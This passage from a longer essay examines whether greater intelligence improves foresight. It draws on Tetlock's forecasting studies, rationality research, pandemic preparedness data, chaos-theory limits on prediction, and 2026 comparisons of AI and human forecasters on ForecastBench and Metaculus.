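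Specialists did have a clear advantage in one field. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), reports the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

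| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Pakistan, North Korea and India all acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years. The specialists had given them average probabilities of 71% to 75% of doing so, and the generalists 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to most of the countries that never acquired them, including Japan and Saudi Arabia, although they gave Iran 52%.

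The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when a subject is fairly regular, but not so regular that anyone can see the pattern. Specialists know which technology and motives a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, but borders change for too many different reasons for such knowledge to help much. The evidence is thin, because only three countries on the list acquired nuclear weapons and the forecasters were few and rushed. If he is right, though, expertise should help less with novel problems, because specialists have no past cases from which to learn the pattern.

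Tetlock's specialists knew more about their subjects than the outsiders did but weren't necessarily more intelligent, so none of this tests intelligence itself. A later tournament, which the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, tested this. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that people who did better on a test of abstract puzzles also tended to forecast better, as did people who were more open-minded. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10%. The best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, stayed good from one year to the next, though superforecasters have since made large errors about AI progress. So intelligence does help people forecast, at least when someone else has written the questions.

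### Intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent decades studying how far intelligence protects people from errors in reasoning. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think rationally despite adequate intelligence. In his view, intelligence tests measure how well people reason when they know a problem needs careful thought, but rationality also requires recognising such problems without being told.

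An experiment by Stanovich and Richard West illustrates his view. In *On the failure of cognitive ability to predict myside and one-sided thinking biases* (2008), they told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Of the students told the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the SAT, an American university admission test that correlates strongly with IQ, were just as biased as the rest.

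The students saw only one version of the question, so they had no cue to a possible double standard. The same thing happens with framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether a question describes lives saved or lives lost. Stanovich and West found that high scorers were about as susceptible as low scorers when each person saw only one description. When people see both, high scorers are somewhat more likely to notice that the choice is the same and to answer consistently. Intelligence helped more when the problem was easy to see, as one would expect if noticing problems is partly a separate ability.

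Intelligent people are more rational on the whole, though they have hardly any advantage in avoiding some biases, such as favouring one's own side. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking in *The Rationality Quotient*. Total scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with measures of cognitive ability, which accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores.

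### The country that ranked first

Institutions can also know a great deal about a danger and still handle it badly. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, mostly about whether it had things like laboratories, emergency plans and outbreak detection systems. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100. The average was 40.2, and the three organizations warned that no country was fully prepared.

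COVID-19 appeared about two months later. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths from it, more than any other country.

Early studies found that this was not an isolated case. Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the index did not predict how well they responded. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had a heavier burden of COVID-19. Taken at face value, these findings would mean that preparing for a pandemic was useless or even harmful.

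There are two good reasons not to take it at face value. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and have many old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. They also tend to count deaths more completely than other countries do. India had reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 4.7 million more people had died there than would have without the pandemic.

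An invented example shows how much age can matter. Suppose the disease kills 10 in every 1,000 people over 65 and 0.5 in every 1,000 younger people in a reference country. At those rates, we would expect 2.4 deaths per 1,000 people in a country where 20% of people are over 65, and 0.88 in a country where 4% are. If both countries lose 1.5 per 1,000, their raw death rates are the same, but the older country has done well, with 0.63 times its expected deaths, and the younger one has done badly, with 1.7 times.

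Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made this kind of adjustment in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used estimates of all excess deaths instead of official COVID-19 deaths, compared them with the number expected from each country's age structure, and adjusted for income. Countries with higher scores on the index then had fewer deaths than expected. This result calls for a little caution, mainly because it did not hold when the researchers used the World Health Organization's or *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths, but also because some of the index's creators were involved in the study.

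*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) also adjusted for age and under-reporting but came to a different conclusion. It compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Preparedness probably helped somewhat, and the claim that it made things worse is almost certainly an artefact of differences in age and under-reporting. But how much it helped is still uncertain, and no adjustment makes the American result look like the result expected of the best-prepared country in the world.

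From January to August 2019, the US federal government ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a pandemic in which a new flu virus spread from China, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* (New York Times, 2020) reports that the exercise exposed equipment shortages and confusion about which agency was in charge. So officials had noticed the danger, made a reasonable estimate of its size and had at least the outline of a plan. They failed mainly at the fourth step of foresight, acting in time. In February 2020, for instance, faulty test kits from the country's public health agency delayed testing for weeks.

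### Whether machines would share these failures

Defenders of the first view can reply that these failures are specific to humans. The experts were busy and had little to lose, the students favoured their own country's cars, and the American government couldn't get its agencies to work together. A machine doesn't have to get bored, protect a reputation or argue with a rival department, so its foresight might grow with its knowledge even though people's doesn't.

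A lack of incentives could partly explain the results of Tetlock's study. He had promised the experts anonymity and held no formal competition, and forecasters did much better in the later tournament, which rewarded accuracy. But the specialists and the outsiders had worked under the same conditions, so a lack of incentives doesn't easily explain why the specialists' extra knowledge helped so little. Border changes seem to be inherently hard to predict, which would make them hard for a machine to predict too.

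The reply is a reasonable guess about Stanovich's experiments, but it needs testing. Although a machine has no country to be loyal to, language models learn from text written by people who are loyal to theirs. The framing results are harder to dismiss because they don't involve loyalty. To avoid the error, a machine would have to describe the problem another way without being asked.

The reply is most convincing for the pandemic, at least as a defence of the machine's own foresight. A system that could carry out its own plan would not have had to wait for several agencies to agree. If it could only give advice, it would have been in much the same position as the people who ran Crimson Contagion, whose warnings were broadly right but did not lead to enough preparation.

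The reply doesn't address the arguments about AI itself. Strange intelligence would be a feature of machines, and a machine with unlimited patience might still need to fail at something new before it could do it well. Some errors of existing models also have different causes from human errors. Language models sometimes recall a fact that should change a forecast and then discard it, and career incentives can't explain that.

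## The view that the future is only partly predictable

Some people think that even a machine that knew every recorded fact, took all of them into account and reasoned without mistakes would still miss much of what matters, because the information that would settle the future isn't available to anybody in the present. On this view, extra intelligence helps only up to a point.

### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and where everything was at one moment. If it could also analyse all this data, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, start from this claim and argue that no real mind could see the future this clearly, even in a universe that runs on exact laws. They consider a superintelligence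 whose thinking power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics, so anything that limits it also limits every weaker mind.

Their argument relies on chaos. A chaotic system follows exact rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor in every period. Laplace's intelligence could predict such a system because it would know the starting state perfectly. A real observer knows it only approximately, because instruments have finite precision and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect knowledge at the scale of atoms. Usually a small error stays small, but in a chaotic system it grows until it is as large as the difference between one typical state and another. After that, the forecast is no better than a typical state picked at random.

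*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, illustrates this with a simple rule: square the last number and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.82, then −1.22, without ever repeating. Suppose the numbers are an object's position in metres each second. An observer whose first measurement is wrong by about the width of an atom starts from 0.5000000001 instead. The two series look the same for about 44 seconds and then become unrelated.

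While errors are small, the same arithmetic applies to other chaotic systems. An initial error of δ grows to about δ · e^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest that the user can accept. Solving for the time gives the formula in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the physics:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

- T is the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast is good enough.
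- λ is the rate at which errors grow, known as the Lyapunov exponent.
- Δ is the largest acceptable error.
- δ is the error in the initial measurement.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, if errors in a temperature forecast double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. If the forecaster can measure today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can accept an error of 1 degree, the horizon is ln 10 / ln 2, or 3.3 days. With measurements a thousand times better, it is 13.3 days. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand.

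The same pattern appeared in the conference paper's simple rule. Measuring the starting state a million times more accurately extended the prediction horizon from 49 seconds to 74. Even measuring to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, would only roughly triple the horizon. The paper concludes that a superintelligence may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

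That conclusion is too strong, because a gain can be small compared with the effort and still matter a great deal. In the Ahr valley, a reliable forecast just one day ahead would have left enough time to clear the campsites and ground floors, without the need for ten more days. The paper itself acknowledges that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

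For the weather, though, the formula is too optimistic, because it implies that forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they measure accurately enough. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that forecasts of fluids seem to have a fixed horizon, however small the initial error. The usual explanation is that small eddies change faster than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error in medium-sized eddies takes 8 days to spoil the forecast for the largest weather systems. An error in eddies half that size takes 4 days to reach the medium-sized ones, an error in the next size down takes 2 days, and so on. Measuring ever smaller eddies then adds 8, 4, 2 and 1 days, then half a day, and the total never reaches 16 days.

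In simulations, the limit on weather prediction is about two weeks. Selz and Craig write in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny disturbances in conventional weather models grow quickly where warm air rises and moisture condenses, then spread until they affect even the largest weather patterns. Heninger and Johnson say that current weather simulations are useful for about 10 days, after which historical averages for the place are more accurate. If both figures are right, a superintelligence with perfect instruments could extend the best forecasts by only a few days.

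### What stays predictable

Chaos leaves some things predictable. The numbers in the simple rule always stay between −2 and 2, and we can know this without measuring the starting number carefully. Heninger and Johnson say that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics remain predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can say in March whether it will pour in the Ahr valley on 14 July, but old records can show roughly how often such rain falls there, which is what a planner needs to know before allowing a campsite beside the river. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at this kind of prediction and might find patterns that people have missed.

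In more complicated systems, even the statistics can be unpredictable, and Heninger and Johnson describe two ways this happens. Chaos can be non-stationary, which means that the statistics change unpredictably over time. If the frequency of extreme rain behaved like this, a planner with a perfect record of the past still would not know how high to build a levee. Chaos can also be multistable, which means that the system settles into one of several patterns depending on how it starts. If a planet's climate could become either wet or dry because of an initial difference too small to measure, nobody could forecast even its average rainfall.

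How much this limits foresight depends on the danger. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts, the research group Heninger and Johnson wrote for, covers several. Hurricanes and droughts depend on the weather, so their timing is hard to predict. The slow movement of rock deep in the Earth may also be chaotic, but errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so they don't prevent us from predicting a volcanic eruption next month. Eruptions also usually have warning signs. Earthquakes are harder to predict, partly because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure.

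Human behaviour is a less certain case. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors that typically grow within a second, but Heninger and Johnson say it is an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. People are predictable in some respects. For example, most of them go to work on Monday. Heninger and Johnson still think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. If so, some of the problems people cause are inherently unpredictable too.

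### Problems that come from new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper doubted prediction for a reason unrelated to chaos. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific means. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper also argued that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results. The horizon formula avoids this difficulty because Boffetta and colleagues assume an observer outside the system.

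Popper's argument is about discoveries, which no one can predict in full without making them. Problems are different, because people can predict a flood before it happens. The argument doesn't apply to the many dangers that arise from rivers, viruses or ageing populations without anyone learning anything new. Popper himself accepted that some predictions about society are possible.

The argument does apply to problems that new knowledge creates. Nobody in 1800 could have planned an evacuation for a nuclear accident, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. But even here, a useful warning doesn't require the whole discovery. H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, three decades before anyone built one. He foresaw the problem even though he got the physics wrong (his bombs went on exploding for years). One novelist's success is weak evidence,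 because people forget the novels whose predictions turned out to be wrong.

Popper's limit also depends on who is predicting. A superintelligence could foresee a human discovery by making it first, and could then warn people about the consequences. It couldn't do this for its own later discoveries. If it made those quickly, the kind of problems it is least able to foresee would also arrive quickly. It could reduce this danger by investigating the consequences of each discovery before using it, but that requires caution as much as foresight.

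### How close people are to the limit

Even if prediction has a limit, AI could be much better at it than people unless people are already close to that limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people often are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that games such as chess are a misleading guide to superintelligence. Computers dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, at which humans are poor. Narayanan and Kapoor say few real tasks are like this, and that for those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest.

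In many other areas, they say, the "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in the thing itself, is high, and people are essentially as good as anyone can be. They therefore predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident of this when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

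Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making a claim that events can refute. But they acknowledge that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If an AI beat the best teams only because its probabilities were better calibrated, they could say that this didn't count. Those probabilities would still help someone decide whether to evacuate a town.

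Results so far don't show whether AI has reached the limit of what can be predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead, though the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024. We would see parity if AI had reached the limit, but also if it were still improving and just passing the human level.

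The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Kaj Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, give one reason to think that people are near the limit of what can be predicted. They attribute the poor long-range forecasts of the experts Philip Tetlock studied to the world rather than to the experts, and call the task simply impossible. They point out that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, and nobody could have predicted how.

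Tetlock's later results suggest that some long-range political questions are more predictable than others. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their knowledge could not have helped if the task were impossible. Specialists had no such advantage on border changes, where accuracy fell faster as the forecast period lengthened.

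Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They take this to mean that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, where rules of thumb work better than detailed prediction. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is difficult, and that chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma. It concludes that the argument may show that the gap between people and a superintelligence is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

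Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't show that people are near it. Human intelligence stopped where it did partly for biological reasons, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that a brain uses. It would be odd if these happened to stop it just where further intelligence becomes useless. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, while computer models already handle thousands of variables. He also notes that the limit can change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until theory and instruments made the weather more predictable.

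The point about biology is weaker than it looks, because if the limit on some task is low, every reasonably intelligent mind will end up close to it without any coincidence. For example, a child and a supercomputer draw at noughts and crosses. A better test of whether people are at the limit is whether forecasters still differ in skill, because people at the limit should all do about equally well.

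Sotala reports that superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters predicting events 100 days ahead. In a chaotic system, where errors grow exponentially at a fixed rate λ, a forecaster whose starting error was a tenth of the acceptable error would have to reduce it to a thousandth to triple the horizon. World politics may not follow this formula, but superforecasters certainly didn't have data a hundred times better than everyone else's. The other forecasters must have been making poor use of the data they had. They were therefore well short of the limit of predictability, but the comparison doesn't show how close the superforecasters are to it.

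### The dispute between Reeves and Alexander

In the summer of 2026, two writers who both expect great things of AI disagreed about whether it would excel at forecasting. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, treated Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting as a test case that should be decided within about two years. If AI levelled off near the best human forecasters, they might also be right about other skills. If it kept improving, people should expect it to keep improving at other skills too.

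Daniel Reeves replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most things people want to predict are about as hard to forecast as next month's weather. He expects AI to become slightly better than the best humans at forecasting and then to run out of things it can predict. Reeves had helped write a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. The markets did best at predicting American football, baseball and film box office takings, but a poll or a very simple statistical model did almost as well.

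Alexander's answer, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, reports that the markets' advantage in that study was 3% for sports and 6% for films. He thinks these figures understate the improvement because they are reductions in root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome), which better forecasting barely reduces when contests are close. Someone who gives every team a 50% chance has an error of 0.5. If one team in each game really has a 60% chance, a forecaster who knows this has an error of 0.49, which is only 2% lower. If the true chance were 90%, that forecaster's error would be 0.3, which is 40% lower.

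Sport is full of close contests because leagues use salary caps and draft rules to keep teams evenly matched. In the study, a model that used the teams' records and which team was at home beat a model that used only home advantage by 0.8 percentage points. The market did better by another 0.4 points, half the gain from adding the teams' records. For films, the simple model already included how many screens were showing a film and how often people had searched for it online, so it could easily tell a blockbuster from an obscure art film.

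Geopolitics seems more predictable than sports. Alexander calculates that the sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. A constant 50% scores 0.25, so the professionals still have an average error of about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that better forecasting could remove.

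Alexander is right that the 3% and 6% understate what the markets achieved. But the same arithmetic also supports Reeves. In a league where the true odds of every game are 60–40, an error of 0.49 is the best anyone can do, including a superintelligence. The study can't show which of them is right about how much forecasts can still improve, because it compares forecasters with each other and doesn't measure the limit of what can be predicted. A market and a simple model could score alike because both are near that limit, or because both miss the same things.

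Alexander also guesses how good AI forecasting could get, using a rough scale where an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He calculates that AI will level off at 56 if it beats the best humans by as much as the markets beat the simple models, and will reach 65 if it beats them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, claims to beat ordinary superforecasters. He admits that such comparisons can't be convincing. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will end up far better at forecasting than the top humans.

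Reeves narrows the disagreement in a footnote, where he says that he means the next couple of years and that his claim may not hold for an actual superintelligence. He also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's wider conclusion, and expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, but not forecasting. If he is right, a system's capability could outgrow its foresight even if the system had no weaknesses, because forecasting has a lower limit than engineering or mathematics.

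### Preparing without a forecast

People can often prepare for things they can't predict, as when they build a roof without knowing when it will rain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, points out that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to cope with whatever comes.

Pinball shows the difference between predicting events and coping with them. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. At that rate, an error the width of an atom grows in twelve bounces to more than two centimetres, almost the width of the ball. *You can't predict a game of pinball* infers that there is a limit to how well anyone can play. A commenter objects that the calculation leaves out the player's use of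 the flippers. A good player keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table and corrects its path whenever it comes back.

However, AI Impacts says that controlling a chaotic system requires correcting signals that arrive faster than its errors grow. A superintelligence therefore could not set a plan in motion and leave it alone for years. Sotala accepts this and expects an AI to adjust as events unfold, as human experts do. He also argues that a forecaster who misses a shock may still be good at predicting what follows. Superforecasters might not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could have estimated whether the United States would then threaten the Taliban. This ability is useful when a problem develops slowly, but it doesn't help if the initial shock is fatal.

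Foresight therefore has a limit, which is lowest for the exact timing of events in chaotic systems, higher for how often they happen, and higher still for whether they can happen at all. Knowing that an event can happen may be enough to justify a levee or a stockpile. The arguments from chaos and from future knowledge don't show that foresight stops improving before it reaches the limit. If they did, they would also rule out further human progress, as *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out. The gap between current foresight and the limit appears to be a few days for weather forecasts, but nobody has measured it for wars, epidemics and new technologies.

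## Whether more capable AI models make better forecasts

Several organisations now run contests in which AI models and skilled people forecast the same kinds of events before anyone knows the outcome. These contests test only the estimating step of foresight. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead. A year later the best AI systems had roughly caught up on questions about the next few months. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from general capability, and whether it extends to the questions that matter most in preparing for a new problem.

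### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates using regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or publish forecasts.

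The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before, which suits language models. Market questions more often require judgement about a one-off event.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the institute reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute also found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the two kinds of question combined.

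"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least that much, in that direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the other two developers were between 0.14 and 0.16. Those two differences could easily be luck, but they could also be real and too small for the test to confirm.

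### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its objections are worth taking seriously. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

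It also argues that market questions are probably less novel than the institute suggests. The institute's examples include whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can make a reasonable first estimate for these using a sports database or a climate record.

ForecastBench adjusts for how hard each question was, so the age of the human forecasts matters less. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved so far, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters were better by 0.0173. Cassi's system was better than the market by 0.0220, on later questions.

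This comparison would be unfair if one side had faced questions on which the market is easier to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 ForecastBench forecasts, found that correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006. The analysis doesn't show how well the superforecasters would have done as a team, or with the AI research tools that people have now. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

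Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 on the Brier Index, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. Comparing an AI's score from one month with the human score from another is therefore misleading.

### Borrowing the market's foresight

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that an entrant who simply copied this price would score 70.93 on the index in August 2026, about five points below the superforecasters and six below Cassi's system. Of the 527 entrants with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better.

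The second finding depends on a correction for the number of tests. If hundreds of entrants had no real advantage over the market, a few would still appear to beat it by luck. Dominus found 90 entrants that were not clearly worse than the market, and expected about two of them to look better than it by luck alone. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

However, other people had already singled out those two before the analysis, so Dominus accepts that it is fair to judge them without the correction. Their p-values are then 0.004 and 0.017, which suggests that both probably improved on the market. The test is also slightly harsher than a comparison with the price entrants saw, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the price entrants saw). There was little room for improvement, because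 about half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

Whether the AI systems' forecasts drew on anything beyond the market prices they were shown is less clear. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. ForecastBench runs its own simple bots on the same questions with and without the price. They typically score 51.5 without the price, hardly better than the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time. Their score rises to 68.1 when they are given the price, which is still less than they would get by copying it. The score without the price is low partly because these bots can't search for news.

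The difference between forecasting and copying a market price matters for foresight because a price summarises what many people have already noticed and thought about. Nobody has asked about a new problem yet, so it has no price, and a system that is good at adjusting prices might forecast poorly without one. The same doubt applies to the human scores, because the superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

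Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market data. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. One such success proves little, because an overconfident forecaster also looks good whenever the event happens.

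### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Professional forecasters, selected by Metaculus for their past accuracy, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The professionals can discuss the questions among themselves, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

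The score for each yes-or-no question is

100 · ln(b/p),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. If the bots say 70%, the professionals say 80% and the event happens, the bots score −13.4. If it doesn't happen, they score +40.5, because they gave 30% to the actual outcome and the professionals only 20%. A score of 0 means that the two teams did equally well.

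*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for every season so far. The third column converts each score into how much less probability the bots gave the actual outcome on a typical question.

| Season | Bots' score | Probability given to the outcome | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less | Yes |
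| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% less | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less | No |

The latest difference has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The change between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

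The bots' scores against professional forecasters have not improved steadily. AI models improved a great deal between the summer of 2024 and the summer of 2025, but the bots' scores did not. Each season had about a hundred questions, so the scores are noisy, and the bots' true score could have been about −15 all year. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, however, the gap between the bots and the professionals shrank by much more than luck could easily explain.

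Individual bots' scores also varied widely around the average. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the team of the best ten. In the individual ranking, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

This happened sooner than Metaculus expected. In February 2026, it projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). That projection was for ordinary models with a standard set of instructions, but the bots in the table include systems built specially for forecasting.

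### The September 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which had hundreds of entrants. Entrants made forecasts over a four-month horizon, including the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship.

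According to Astral Codex Ten, people took the first two places in the previous Cup and an AI came third. Luck strongly affects the ranking because a season has only about fifty questions. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close.

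Betting with real money also provides some evidence. The forecasting company FutureSearch lets its AI bet on the prediction market Kalshi when it estimates that a price is wrong. Between June and September 2026, its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6%. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that result is harder to interpret. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best results among many gamblers will always include some very lucky ones.

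Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events has narrowly held so far. In Metaculus's comparison, the closest thing to a fair test of it, the bots have matched the human forecasters but not beaten them. A clear lead for the bots over the next season or two would be strong evidence against the prediction, provided it included the geopolitical questions. The simpler sceptical claim that language models can only imitate forecasters and will never match good ones is already untenable.

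### General capability or better tools

A forecasting bot consists of a language model and software, often called a harness, that finds information for the model and combines its answers. Cassi's harness breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news about each and removes what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final answer. Mantic, a British company, gives its system paywalled data. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* gives much of the credit for the recent results to data of this kind, from both public and private sources.

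If the contest results depended entirely on the harness and the data, they would provide little evidence about capability. A company could make a mediocre model seem to have foresight by giving it excellent information.

To isolate the effect of the model, Metaculus runs many models with the same instructions and usually the same news service. In spring 2026 it also compared eight pairs of bots that differed mainly in how long the model reasoned before answering. The bot that reasoned longer did better in all eight pairs. If longer reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, though the pairs all answered the same questions and so are not fully independent. Longer reasoning about the same kind of information seems to improve forecasts, which fits the view that foresight is part of intelligence. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored higher than its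 successor, GPT-5.2, although the difference was small enough to be luck.

The advantage from a harness seems to be smaller than the gain from a year of general progress. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, and Metaculus's results from autumn 2025 suggested about nine months. So a good harness can decide who wins a tournament, but over several years better models probably matter more. Expensive tools may not decide even a single tournament. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the bot that won the September Cup, where it beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

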